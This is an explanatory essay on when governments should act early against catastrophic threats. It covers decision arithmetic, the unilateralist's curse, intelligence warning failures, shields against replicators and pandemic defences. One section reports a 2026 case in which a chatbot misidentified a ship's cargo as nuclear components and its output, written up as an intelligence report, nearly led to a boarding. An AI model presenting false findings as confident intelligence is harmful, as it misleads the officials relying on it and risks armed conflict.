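Economists see value in waiting when a decision cannot be undone and the delay will bring information. Suppose a war would cost 400 and carry a 0.5 per cent chance of a comparable disaster, which makes its expected cost 900. With *p* at 2 per cent and *q* at 0.05, attacking now has an expected benefit of 1,100, for a net gain of 200. Suppose also that inspectors could establish within six months whether the threat is real, but the delay would reduce the war's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.55. The government would then fight only if the threat were real, and its expected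 net gain would rise to 982. Even if the inspectors missed half of all real threats and raised a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other cases, the expected net gain from waiting would still be about 450.

Most of the benefit of inspecting first comes from avoiding needless wars, since 49 out of 50 immediate attacks would hit a country that posed no such threat. But if the war's chance of success would drop to 0.15 during the inspection, the government would be slightly worse off than if it had attacked at once, even with perfect inspectors.

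Preparation is one way to secure the option Sunstein describes. In this example, a stockpile that raised *q* from 0.05 to 0.5 would be worth up to 900. It would also cut the value of attacking from 1,100 to 200, well below the war's expected cost. A government that can prepare should therefore work out what preparation would achieve before deciding it must attack.

In December 2004, after American inspectors had failed to find the weapons that the 2002 intelligence estimate had attributed to Iraq, bloggers argued over how far this reasoning applies to preventive war. The judge Richard Posner (2004), in *Posner [Chicago]: Preventive War Commentary*, conceded that Iraq showed how hard it is to gauge the likelihood or size of a future attack. But he denied that this was a compelling argument against preventive war, since a state that waits until the probability of an attack reaches one has,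 by definition, already been attacked.

The economist John Quiggin, blogging as John Q (2004), replied in *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle* that the results of a war are much harder to foresee than those of a few months' delay. During a delay the threat either grows or fades, and at worst the state fights later on less favourable terms. He also argued that formal estimates leave out surprises, most of which are unpleasant, and so tend to be too optimistic about the action somebody wants to take. In the decision rule, an advocate of war would tend to set *C* and *d* too low and *e* too high. Before the invasion of Iraq, the alternative was to let Blix finish his inspections. Officials argued against this partly because they did not want to invade in summer or keep troops waiting in Kuwait until autumn, reasons that Quiggin found absurdly trivial in retrospect.

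History offers some support for his caution. According to *Consequentialism for beginners* (2004), many of the dangers that prompted calls for such wars resolved themselves peacefully, and many planned quick strikes turned into long wars. But the post gives no count, so it cannot show how often waiting went badly.

Readers of Quiggin's post objected that his asymmetry depends on which option one calls waiting. One wrote that President Bush saw the unknown danger in the existing situation, where Iraqi weapons might reach terrorists. Another asked why the same argument would not count against costly action on global warming. A third defended Quiggin, pointing out that a state can always start a war later but cannot undo one it has started. That is true of most disputes between states, but less true of a pathogen or a self-replicating machine, which a government may have no chance to stop after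 someone releases it.

Huntsman gives a better guide to when waiting should stop. He imagines the crew of a leaking ship in the Arctic who will drown in two days unless they turn back within the hour, and a captain who refuses to turn. The crew can keep looking for another way out until the last moment at which action would still work, but they have to decide by then, even though the harm is two days away. For a government, that moment comes just before *e* falls sharply. Officials who want to act earlier should be able to say what they would lose by waiting another month.

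### Whether a large enough loss justifies anything

Two days after Posner's post, *Invading the Moon* (Healy, 2004) relayed a satirical reply. Its pseudonymous author put the chance of an attack from the moon at about five in a billion, but said the loss would include the end of civilisation and all life on Earth. Posner's kind of arithmetic seemed to imply that the United States should strike the moon first.

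The joke works against anyone who multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss and stops there. It works less well against the full decision rule. Dividing both sides by *L* gives

*C*/*L* + *d* < *p*(*e* − *q*).

As *L* grows, *C*/*L* shrinks towards zero but *d* stays the same, so the financial cost becomes unimportant and the decision depends on comparing two risks of catastrophe. Even if an attack on the moon were certain to work and waiting were hopeless, the attack would need to have less than a five-in-a-billion chance of causing a comparable disaster on Earth to be justified. Nobody could show that the risk from any large military campaign is that low.

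Bostrom made a similar comparison in 2002 with a rule of thumb he calls Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. He offers it as a way to set priorities and accepts that other moral aims matter too. He rejects maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad, because extinction is possible whatever anyone does. People who followed maximin would therefore enjoy the present as if extinction were about to happen.

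The objection still applies when a measure is expensive but harmless. If *d* is zero, a large enough *L* would justify spending any amount on telescopes to watch for an invasion from the moon. One reply is that money is limited and many improbable catastrophes compete for it, so a planner should fund the measures that prevent the most expected harm per dollar. Another is that nobody has evidence for a figure like five in a billion. The true chance could be a thousand times smaller, and the justified spending would shrink with it. These replies don't set a minimum probability, but they rule out spending everything on one improbable catastrophe.

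The case for strong measures does not require an infinite *L*. Bostrom counted disasters well short of extinction as devastation because he thought they could outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He argued that even people who distrust government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent occasional region-wide destruction. Much of that argument depends on the word "necessary", which implies that *e* is high and *q* is low.

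Comparing expected losses also leaves out what a government owes to people who have done nothing wrong, so it could favour killing them on a 2 per cent suspicion. Huntsman rules this out by requiring a commander first to believe, with near certainty and good reason, that an unjust aggressor is poised to attack, and only then to compare the risks of striking and not striking. Bostrom's 2002 case for force does not require such an aggressor, but it assumes that catastrophe is otherwise highly probable. Neither defends using force on a remote chance of catastrophe, so anyone who does needs an argument beyond the size of *L*.

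### One state, a coalition or everyone

The people who estimate threats often have reasons to get them wrong. Stern and Wiener cite the retired Israeli general Shlomo Brom, who found that intelligence analysts had learned to give bleak assessments because their superiors punished them for underestimating a threat but hardly minded if they exaggerated one. The public tends to underrate rare disasters until one happens and to overrate them afterwards. Stern and Wiener therefore want a White House office of experts to review counter-terrorism measures in advance, as officials already do for health and environmental regulations.

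Internal review would help one government judge better, but several governments may each be able to act. The American law professor John Yoo, who served in the Bush Justice Department, proposed in 2004 that states interpret self-defence as a cost-benefit test, weighing the probability and harm of an attack with weapons of mass destruction against the cost and effectiveness of preventing it. His test resembles the decision rule above, with each state supplying its own estimates.

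*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why letting each government decide for itself would produce too many attacks, even if every government meant well. Suppose ten states can each carry out a strike that would do more harm than good, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it justified. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Under this unilateralist's curse, the most alarmed government decides for everybody, and the problem gets worse as more actors become able to act.

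In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and his co-authors say this triggered Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, but they think it may be too soon to say whether his decision was a mistake.

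They suggest that people in this position share their information, make allowance for probably being the most alarmed person in the group, or defer to a group decision such as a majority vote. A vote prevents false alarms but can also produce missed threats. Suppose that each of the ten states has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly favouring a strike when the threat is false, but only a 40 per cent chance of favouring one when the threat is real:

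| States that must agree | Chance of attacking over a false threat | Chance of acting against a real one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 40% | 99% |
| 2 of 10 | 9% | 95% |
| 3 of 10 | 1% | 83% |
| 6 of 10 | 0.0003% | 17% |
| 10 of 10 | almost zero | 0.01% |

Requiring two or three states to agree removes most of the false alarms and keeps most of the protection, provided each state judges independently. If the states rely on the same mistaken informant, they will all be wrong, and a vote will not help much. If only states able to strike have a vote, the result may favour striking, because states that thought such attacks unwise may never have built the means to carry them out.

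Bostrom and colleagues point out that a veto produces the same problem in reverse. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block a resolution on the use of force. If each had an independent 20 per cent chance of opposing a justified action, at least one would block it about 67 per cent of the time. This fits Bostrom's 2002 argument that consensus among states is slow, difficult and in many cases impossible, so a powerful state or a coalition may have to act without it.

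A panel commissioned by the UN Secretary-General took the opposite view in 2004. Stern and Wiener quote its conclusion that a state with good evidence should take its case to the Security Council, which can authorise preventive force. If the Council refuses and the danger is not imminent, the panel reasoned, there is by definition time to try persuasion, deterrence and containment and then ask again. That argument is weakest when warning time is shorter than lead time. The panel also opposed letting states act without the Council's approval for a reason that does not depend on timing: "Allowing one to so act is to allow all." Opponents of a lower threshold still fear that states would use it as a pretext for aggression, according to the Federalist Society's *2026 Mike Lewis Memorial Forum* (2026), a debate in which Yoo took part.

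Critics of the 2016 paper doubt that acting alone is generally bad. The paper itself admits that much progress came from dissidents who defied their contemporaries, and it discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, relies heavily on this admission. The paper responds that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a little extra defiance did them good. A record of leaks and scientific dissent is also weak evidence about air strikes. Another forum post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, argues that the curse does not automatically affect every agent. An actor who knows that others have seen similar evidence and held back can demand stronger evidence before acting. In the 2016 paper's model, the right threshold for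 action nearly doubles when the number of actors rises from two to four.

States could avoid some of the delay by settling who decides before any threat appears. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until February 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on guidelines. They belonged to one profession and were restraining themselves, which is far easier than agreeing to attack somebody else. A coalition that wanted to move as fast would need to agree beforehand what evidence it required, which measures that evidence would justify, and how many members had to consent.

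## What intelligence services can see before anyone shows intent

If a coalition agrees beforehand what evidence it requires, it has to choose evidence that somebody can collect. Spies sometimes learn of a leader's decision directly, but a government that acts early often acts before the leader has decided anything. Its analysts therefore have to work from capability, looking at what a possible enemy is buying, building and testing, and asking what those activities could be for.

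Intelligence services distinguish strategic warning (a danger is growing) from tactical warning (a particular actor is about to strike). In *Anticipating Surprise*, the American analyst Cynthia Grabo (2002) uses "tactical warning" more narrowly, for what radar operators or a front-line commander can see once the attackers are moving. She specialised in warning for three decades and wrote the book in the early 1970s as a classified textbook. In her account, analysts can sometimes give strategic warning weeks or months ahead, and they need not include a date.

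A government can receive strategic warning early enough to prepare, but such warning seldom identifies whom to arrest or what to bomb. Tactical warning provides that detail, but too late to develop a vaccine. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) call for strategic warning about new technologies that covers their unintended uses as well as their emergence.

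### Building a list of indicators

To build a watch list, analysts suppose that the adversary has already decided to make or use the weapon, and work back through the steps this would require. Grabo calls each expected step an indicator, and calls information that someone is taking that step an indication. Most steps also have an innocent explanation, which the list should include.

| What analysts watch | Possible indicator | Innocent explanation |
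|---|---|---|
| Materials | A country imports more of a restricted material than its industry uses | It is stocking up before prices rise |
| People | Leading specialists stop publishing | They have taken commercial jobs |
| Purchases | An unknown firm orders specialised equipment through several countries | It is an ordinary trading company |
| Facilities | Soldiers guard a civilian laboratory | It stores dangerous samples |
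| Tests | The army closes a remote site for some weeks | It is testing protective clothing |

The absence of something can also be an indication. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He guessed correctly that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. But papers on a subject can also stop appearing because scientists have lost interest in it.

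Analysts then assign somebody to look for each indicator, and they keep what comes in even if it seems worthless. Grabo thought the best warnings came from rereading months of material, because a report that looked ridiculous when it arrived may fit a later pattern. She also noted that new indications may stop arriving a week or two before a surprise attack. An analyst who reads only the latest reports may conclude that the danger is receding when in fact the attackers have finished preparing.

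A government can turn some entries on the list into triggers, which are observations that it agrees in advance will set off a stated measure. One unexplained purchase might trigger a request to inspect, and two unrelated indications might trigger work on a vaccine. But a government using a list based on past programmes will miss an adversary who takes a new route, and an adversary who knows what is on the list can avoid being seen.

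### Why leaders ignore some warnings and act on others

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that intelligence failures are inevitable. He blamed the leaders who receive intelligence more often than the people who collect or analyse it. The evidence is usually ambiguous, and busy leaders interpret it according to what they already expect. Reforms tend to replace one error with another. For example, if analysts warn on weaker evidence, they miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, until leaders stop listening.

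Grabo describes a meeting where someone pointed out that analysts using indicators had correctly forecast both the North Korean attack of 1950 and China's intervention in the war. A newcomer replied that they couldn't have done a very good job, "because no one believed you". *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* cites work by Douglas Borer, Stephen Twining and Randy Burkett, who argue that US intelligence gave clear warning of the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. They say presidents and defence officials largely failed to recognise the warnings because they were pursuing policies at odds with them.

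Erik Dahl, a former US naval intelligence officer, compared intelligence failures with successes in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), because studying failures alone can't show what makes a warning succeed. Before Pearl Harbor, American leaders had plenty of strategic warning that war with Japan was likely, but nothing precise about a raid on Hawaii. Six months later, US codebreakers knew that Japan planned to attack a place it called "AF", and suspected that this was Midway. They had the Midway garrison send an uncoded radio message saying it was short of fresh water, and soon intercepted a Japanese message reporting that AF lacked water. Admiral Chester Nimitz trusted his codebreakers and positioned his carriers to meet the attack.

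Dahl found the same pattern in terrorism, where precise information, often from an informant or a tip-off, stopped far more plots than broad assessments did. He concluded that a warning prevents an attack when it is specific and reaches leaders willing to listen.

This is discouraging for a government that wants to stop an attack before anyone has planned it. But Dahl tested only whether somebody prevented the attack, and a vaccine stockpile bought on strategic warning would fail that test even if it later saved a million lives. His cases support demanding precise evidence before coercion, but they are much less useful for judging how vague a warning can be and still justify preparation.

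### The Soviet weapons programme behind a drug industry

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons. Within two years it had set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for vaccines and medicines, whose main, secret purpose was to develop biological weapons. Biopreparat grew to employ tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain.

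In the 1970s, American satellites photographed suspected Soviet biological weapons facilities, and analysts knew of a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. In 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological facility. The United States suspected an accident at the facility, while Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The American biologist Matthew Meselson at first found the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility on a single day.

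Washington therefore suspected military sites of breaking the treaty, and said so publicly in the 1980s. It largely missed Biopreparat, the network of supposedly civilian institutes. Biopreparat did make medicines, which the country badly needed, and a plant that grows bacteria for a vaccine looks much like one that grows them for a weapon. The treaty allowed research on protection against disease and did not provide for inspectors. Many Western officials also thought biological weapons had little military value. The United States had given up its own in 1969, and these officials found it hard to believe that another government would spend so heavily on them.

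Even access to the buildings did not establish what the work was for. British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that alarmed them, but their hosts insisted that the work was defensive. Pasechnik was so valuable because he could explain the equipment's purpose. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Soviet officials made the opposite mistake about the United States. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans still had a secret weapons programme until he toured their sites in December 1991.

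### The Iraqi weapons that did not exist

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, after drafting it in less than three weeks. It stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. In 2005, a presidential commission led by the former senator Charles Robb and the judge Laurence Silberman reported that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about these weapons.

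The commission found that analysts had reasoned from Iraq's past. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and hidden programmes from inspectors in the 1990s, so analysts assumed that he still wanted the weapons. After the inspectors left in 1998, analysts had little new information to test that assumption. They took ambiguous evidence as confirmation and missing evidence as proof of concealment. They had therefore put the burden of proof on Iraq before governments demanded that it prove its innocence.

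The claim about biological weapons depended almost entirely on one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who told German intelligence about mobile laboratories. American analysts had no direct access to him before the war, and he had made the story up. The nuclear claim relied heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges that enrich uranium. The Energy Department's experts, who knew more about centrifuges, thought they were better suited to something else, and the tubes turned out to be for rockets.

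In assessing chemical weapons, analysts relied on satellite pictures of tanker trucks at ammunition depots. They took these for decontamination vehicles, which would suggest that chemical weapons were nearby, but such trucks also had ordinary uses. Analysts also thought activity at the depots had increased, when in fact the satellites had begun photographing them more often. Watching a site more often produces more sightings even if activity there stays the same, so a count of sightings means little without a record of how often the site was watched.

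An earlier missed threat had made this false alarm more likely. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme was much more advanced than US agencies had believed, and analysts did not want to underestimate it again. Hussein also behaved ambiguously, and American investigators later concluded that he had wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons.

The commission faulted analysts for not telling leaders how thin the evidence on Iraq's weapons was in 2002. It did not think better analysts would have concluded from that evidence that Iraq had disarmed. It found no sign that politicians had made analysts change their conclusions, but its mandate did not cover how politicians used those conclusions.

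### How the same evidence leads to opposite errors

Laboratories, trucks and metal tubes are dual-use, meaning that they serve both civilian and military purposes. When the evidence fits either explanation, an analyst's starting assumption has a large effect on the conclusion. Bayes' rule shows how large. It multiplies the odds that a weapons programme exists by the ratio

*P*(sign | weapons) / *P*(sign | no weapons),

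which compares how often the sign appears at weapons sites with how often it appears at innocent ones.

Suppose soldiers guard 90 per cent of secret weapons laboratories and 30 per cent of innocent ones. Guards then multiply the odds by three. Three independent signs of that strength multiply them by 27:

| Chance of a programme before the evidence | After one sign | After three independent signs |
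|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 2% | 6% | 36% |
| 50% | 75% | 96% |

An analyst who thinks a treaty member has no use for biological weapons might start near the top row, and one who remembers Iraq's record near the bottom. Even if they agree about every photograph, one will dismiss the danger while the other is nearly certain of it.

Analysts were right to start with a higher probability because of Iraq's record, but they went wrong when they counted that record twice. If an analyst decides that a truck is for decontamination because Iraq once had chemical weapons, the truck is not new evidence that Iraq has them now.

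A sign is more useful if innocent laboratories rarely show it. If a sign appears at half of all weapons laboratories but only 1 per cent of innocent ones, finding it raises the chance that a site is a weapons laboratory from 2 per cent to about 50 per cent, more than three common signs would together. Collectors should therefore spend their time looking for signs that distinguish weapons work from innocent work, even if a real weapons programme might not show them.

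The same arithmetic applies when inspectors find nothing. If an inspection would expose a real programme half the time, each clean result halves the odds that there is one. From an even chance, five clean inspections would lower the probability to about 3 per cent, if each had an independent chance of finding the programme. UN inspectors made hundreds of visits to Iraqi sites between November 2002 and March 2003 without finding any stockpile.

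Even proof of a programme leaves intent open, since the Soviet Union had biological weapons for decades and never attacked the West with them.

### The Chinese ship in 2026

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four anonymous sources.

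An analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intercepted communications and public information, including details from a ship's manifest, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. The chatbot wrongly identified the ship's cargo as nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to write this up as an intelligence report and sent it out.

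Troops were getting ready to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report. They discovered that a chatbot had helped produce it and had misidentified the cargo, and the military called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the report had "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

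People caught the chatbot's error by going back to the underlying evidence, but only at the last moment. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* points out that nobody has disclosed which checks, if any, the report went through before it reached the boarding party. If a required review caught the error, the system worked, though dangerously late. But if the error was caught only because one officer happened to be suspicious, the next false report may get through.

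The analyst also used AI to write the report, which made a guess look like finished intelligence. In the Iraq estimate, too, analysts built on earlier assessments without carrying their doubts forward, but that took years and involved several agencies, while here it took one person with a chatbot. Officials told CNN that there was no single standard for checking AI output and that the technology was putting pressure on analysts to work faster, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. Some sources also thought younger analysts trusted it too readily.

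Speed had little value in this case. A cargo ship is slow and easy to follow, so a few more hours spent reading the manifest would probably have done no harm, while boarding it by mistake risked a clash with a nuclear power. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that three senior Democratic senators have since asked for inspectors general to investigate. They want rules to ensure that no intelligence report goes out with AI-generated errors.

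AI may be more reliable for narrower warning tasks. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that could compare the heat from a suspected missile launch with that from known launches, or spot a faulty sensor before anyone mistakes its signal for an attack. Engineers can test such software on many recorded launches, but they have no comparable archive of secret nuclear cargoes. Agahi cautions that even a system that detects launches well may lack the political context to judge whether one is a real threat.

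### When a correct warning looks like a false alarm

A government that acts on a warning may deter the attacker, which makes the warning look mistaken. This is called the warning paradox. Suppose an agency issues twenty warnings, ten of them about real attacks, and the government's response deters eight of the ten attackers. Only two attacks follow, so the agency seems to have been right 10 per cent of the time, although half its warnings were correct. If leaders lose patience and don't respond to the next twenty such warnings, they will face ten attacks instead of two.

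In the spring of 1973, Israel saw signs that Egypt might attack and put its forces on a costly alert. No attack came. Israeli leaders could not tell whether the alert had deterred Egypt or Egypt had never meant to attack that spring. Military intelligence had thought war unlikely, so its reputation rose. When similar signs appeared in the autumn, its analysts again judged war unlikely, and Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

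Officials can also exploit the paradox by citing every quiet year as proof that their warnings worked. An agency can guard against both mistakes by writing down, before the government responds, what it would expect to learn later if the threat were real. An attacker who called off a plan may leave orders, stores or witnesses behind. In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) argues against sorting warnings into simple successes and failures. The Israeli alert shows why, since nobody could classify it as either without knowing what Egypt intended that spring.

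### Checking a warning before acting on it

In the guarded laboratory example, three independent signs raised a 2 per cent chance to 36 per cent. If all three reports came from the same informant, the chance would still be only about 6 per cent. Analysts therefore need to know where each report came from as well as how many there are. Another source on Iraq's mobile laboratories seemed to support Curveball, but the US Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled that man a fabricator. His claims stayed in circulation because nobody had withdrawn them. By the same reasoning, an analyst would need to mark any passage a chatbot wrote and attach the original documents.

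Readers also need to know how sure the analysts are. In 1951 a US estimate described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who ran the office that produced it, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. US agencies now tie such words to numbers and state their confidence in the evidence separately, but the scale is coarse for catastrophes. Its lowest band, "almost no chance", runs from 1 to 5 per cent. In the earlier example, a stockpile was worth buying at a probability of 0.6 per cent, while war was justified only at 2.5 per cent or more. A president who read "almost no chance" could not tell whether the probability had reached the threshold for war.

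A rival team can work through the same evidence from a different starting assumption. Grabo believed that a minority of analysts had often come closest to the truth in past crises, and the dissenters were right about the aluminium tubes. But dissenters can also reason badly. In 1976 the CIA gave Team B, a panel of outside critics, access to its intelligence on Soviet forces. The panel had no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a new way of tracking submarines without using sound, but suggested that it might have done so anyway. Betts warned that if an agency appoints a permanent devil's advocate, colleagues soon learn to ignore the advocate. A rival team is more useful when it has to say which new observation would prove its opponents right.

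Agencies can see whose judgment deserves trust by scoring analysts' past forecasts. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian analysts and found them accurate on the whole and, if anything, too cautious. Most of those forecasts concerned events that happen fairly often. For a rare catastrophe, a score builds up too slowly to help. If the yearly risk of an attack is 1 per cent, the chance of twenty years without one is 82 per cent. If the risk is 2 per cent, the chance is still 67 per cent, so twenty years without an attack is weak evidence of which risk is correct. Agencies can instead score analysts on the smaller steps in an indicator list, such as whether a plant will open by a certain date or whether inspectors will find what the analysts predict.

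## Building defences before there is an enemy

Some defences, such as stocks of respirators, protect people whoever the attacker turns out to be. A government can pay for them without naming a suspect or guessing at intentions, even if it can't tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant. These defences also have the longest lead times, so they come first.

Bostrom's advice in 2002 to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones is known as differential technological development. It assumes that people will sooner or later invent most of what can be invented, so governments have more influence over the order of inventions than over what is eventually invented. Suppose small groups will be able to make a certain pathogen in ten years and a good defence will take fifteen, leaving the world exposed for five years. If extra funding brings the defence forward by three years and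 restrictions delay the pathogen by two, the gap closes without a permanent ban.

The advice to build defences early is harder to follow when the same discovery helps both attackers and defenders. Bostrom counted such discoveries as neutral for security unless trustworthy countries make them first. Even then, the benefit lasts only while those countries stay ahead.

### A shield against replicators

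In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed protecting the world from dangerous replicators with tiny machines that would find and destroy them, much as white blood cells attack bacteria. He called this an active shield, to distinguish it from a fixed wall. The machines would have to be operating before the first replicators were released, since by Freitas's figures a defender would have only weeks to develop them afterwards. They would also have to cope with whatever an intelligent attacker might design.

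The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes defences against human extinction, later turned the idea into a proposal called NanoShield. Nobody can say how long such a system would take to build or what it would cost, because nobody yet knows how to make the machines.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, thought the shield itself was dangerous. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), he wrote that "nothing could prevent it from developing autoimmune problems" and attacking the biosphere. The Lifeboat Foundation concedes much of this. Its list of possible side effects includes the shield's owners using it to oppress people, and a software bug or hackers making it destructive.

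Joy's objection concerns *d*, the chance of causing a comparable disaster, in the decision rule. For a shield, *d* grows over time because the machines must patrol every year, whether or not anyone ever attacks. A 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophic failure each year comes to almost 5 per cent over fifty years.

Joy proposed giving up the technology altogether instead. Freitas and Merkle replied in 2004 that a ban would fail and would mostly hold back the responsible groups who would otherwise develop defences, leaving no defence against attackers. This is a good argument against a ban, but it doesn't show that a shield would be safe. Design could remove part of the danger. For example, the machines in Freitas's ready-made clean-up fleet would not need to copy themselves, so a faulty batch could do only limited damage. Control of the fleet would still be a problem. The Foresight Institute's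 *Defend Against Physical Threats* is part of a later proposal for "multipolar" shields, which many parties would run so that no single owner could turn the system on everyone else.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a more basic objection in *Missing the boat*, when he declined to join the foundation's advisory board. He thought the risk from replicators was small and that nobody could say with confidence which protective measures would work against such unlikely events, which makes both *p* and *e* guesses.

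The Lifeboat Foundation's first practical step partly answers him. When it opened a fund for the shield, its spokesman ruled out paying for orbiting lasers any time soon (*Launch of NanoShield Fund*, 2008). The money would instead go to a study by Freitas of whether the threat was physically possible. His *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of “Thermal Censorship”* sets out a study of whether machines that build with single atoms could work reliably enough at room temperature to keep copying themselves in the wild. If heat caused too many errors, nobody would need the shield. Such a study is cheap, carries no risk of its own, and could save the whole cost of the defence.

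### Protection against a virus nobody has seen

Pandemics are a better-understood danger, and several defences against them already exist in some form. The biologist Kevin Esvelt argues in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that vaccines can't be the main defence. Scientists can now design a vaccine within a day of sequencing a new virus, but testing, manufacture and distribution take far longer. Britain authorised a COVID-19 vaccine almost eleven months after the virus's genome was first published. Governments now aim for 100 days, but the omicron variant infected a quarter of the United States and perhaps half of Europe within 100 days of first being sequenced. Esvelt told the 80,000 Hours podcast that an outbreak started deliberately in several places at once would spread faster still.

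A skilled attacker could also choose or alter a virus so that known vaccines and drugs don't work against it. Esvelt therefore prefers defences that stop infection by any virus. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues, divides the danger into two kinds. A "stealth" pandemic infects much of the world before anybody notices, as HIV might have done if it had spread more easily. A "wildfire" pandemic is obvious at once, but it spreads and kills so quickly that the people who supply food, water and power may stop going to work.

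Early detection matters most for stealth pandemics. Laboratories would sequence all the genetic material in sewage from airports and aircraft, without looking for any particular germ. Software would then search for fragments that become exponentially more common, since anything that causes a pandemic must spread exponentially for a time. Esvelt estimated that covering all 328 US ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic network at the world's main air hubs might cost tens of millions.

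The system gives earlier warning but doesn't treat anyone. A single site can raise the alarm only after the fragments have clearly multiplied, so Esvelt wants many sites to share their results. The system would also miss an anthrax attack, because anthrax doesn't spread from person to person and so wouldn't show that pattern of growth.

Esvelt's colleagues at the nonprofit SecureBio began this work as the Nucleic Acid Observatory, now called SecureBio Detection. They have sequenced sewage from several American cities, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention samples wastewater from some arriving aircraft. These projects show that the method is practical, but they fall well short of daily sequencing at every major airport.

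For a wildfire pandemic, the priority is to keep essential workers alive and willing to work. Esvelt puts them at about a tenth of the US population, half of them in healthcare. He wants each to have a powered respirator, a mask with a battery-driven pump that supplies filtered air. He estimates that someone sharing a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to 10,000 infectious doses, and that one to six of these would get through even a respirator in perfect condition. He would add germicidal lamps inside the device to kill whatever gets through.

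Workers would need the respirators within days, so a government would have to design, test, buy and store them beforehand. Esvelt estimates that a stockpile for a seventh of the population would cost under $300 per person. In a country of 70 million, the total would be under $3 billion if he means each worker and under $21 billion if he means each inhabitant. Hospitals and factories already use powered respirators, but these are too uncomfortable to wear constantly and hard to take off without touching a contaminated surface. No country has stocked enough for a tenth of its people.

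Cleaner indoor air would protect people who don't know they are in danger. Better ventilation and filters help but are expensive and often noisy. Esvelt's main hope is far-ultraviolet light (200 to 230 nanometres), which kills airborne germs but barely penetrates skin or eyes. In 2022, lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square metres. To compete on price, light-emitting diodes would have to become at least 50 times more efficient. Esvelt also called for many more safety trials, because one of the two main exposure limits was about twenty times stricter than the other.

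Laboratory tests show that the light kills germs, but they don't show whether it prevents many infections in everyday life. A randomised trial of ultraviolet air treatment in Australian nursing homes, published in 2025, found no clear reduction in its main measure. That trial did not use Esvelt's lamps, and residents could still infect each other in untreated rooms. Esvelt expected that today's lamps alone would fail against a new virus as contagious as measles.

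These measures would pay for part of themselves even without an attacker. Esvelt cites an estimate that common infections cost the United States about $300 billion in 2017, so employers might install lamps just to reduce sick leave. Protecting everyone against every conceivable germ would be much harder. Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risks, guesses that some rich countries could run their whole economies under the strictest laboratory safety conditions if they had years of warning, but only with a mobilisation on the scale of the Second World War. No government would order that on speculation. Esvelt's plan is affordable because it protects the people who keep society running and only slows the virus for everyone else.

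### Giving defenders an AI model first

Software defenders got a head start on attackers in 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Through Project Glasswing, the company withheld the model from the public and gave access to between 40 and 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, so they could repair important software before attackers had a similar tool.

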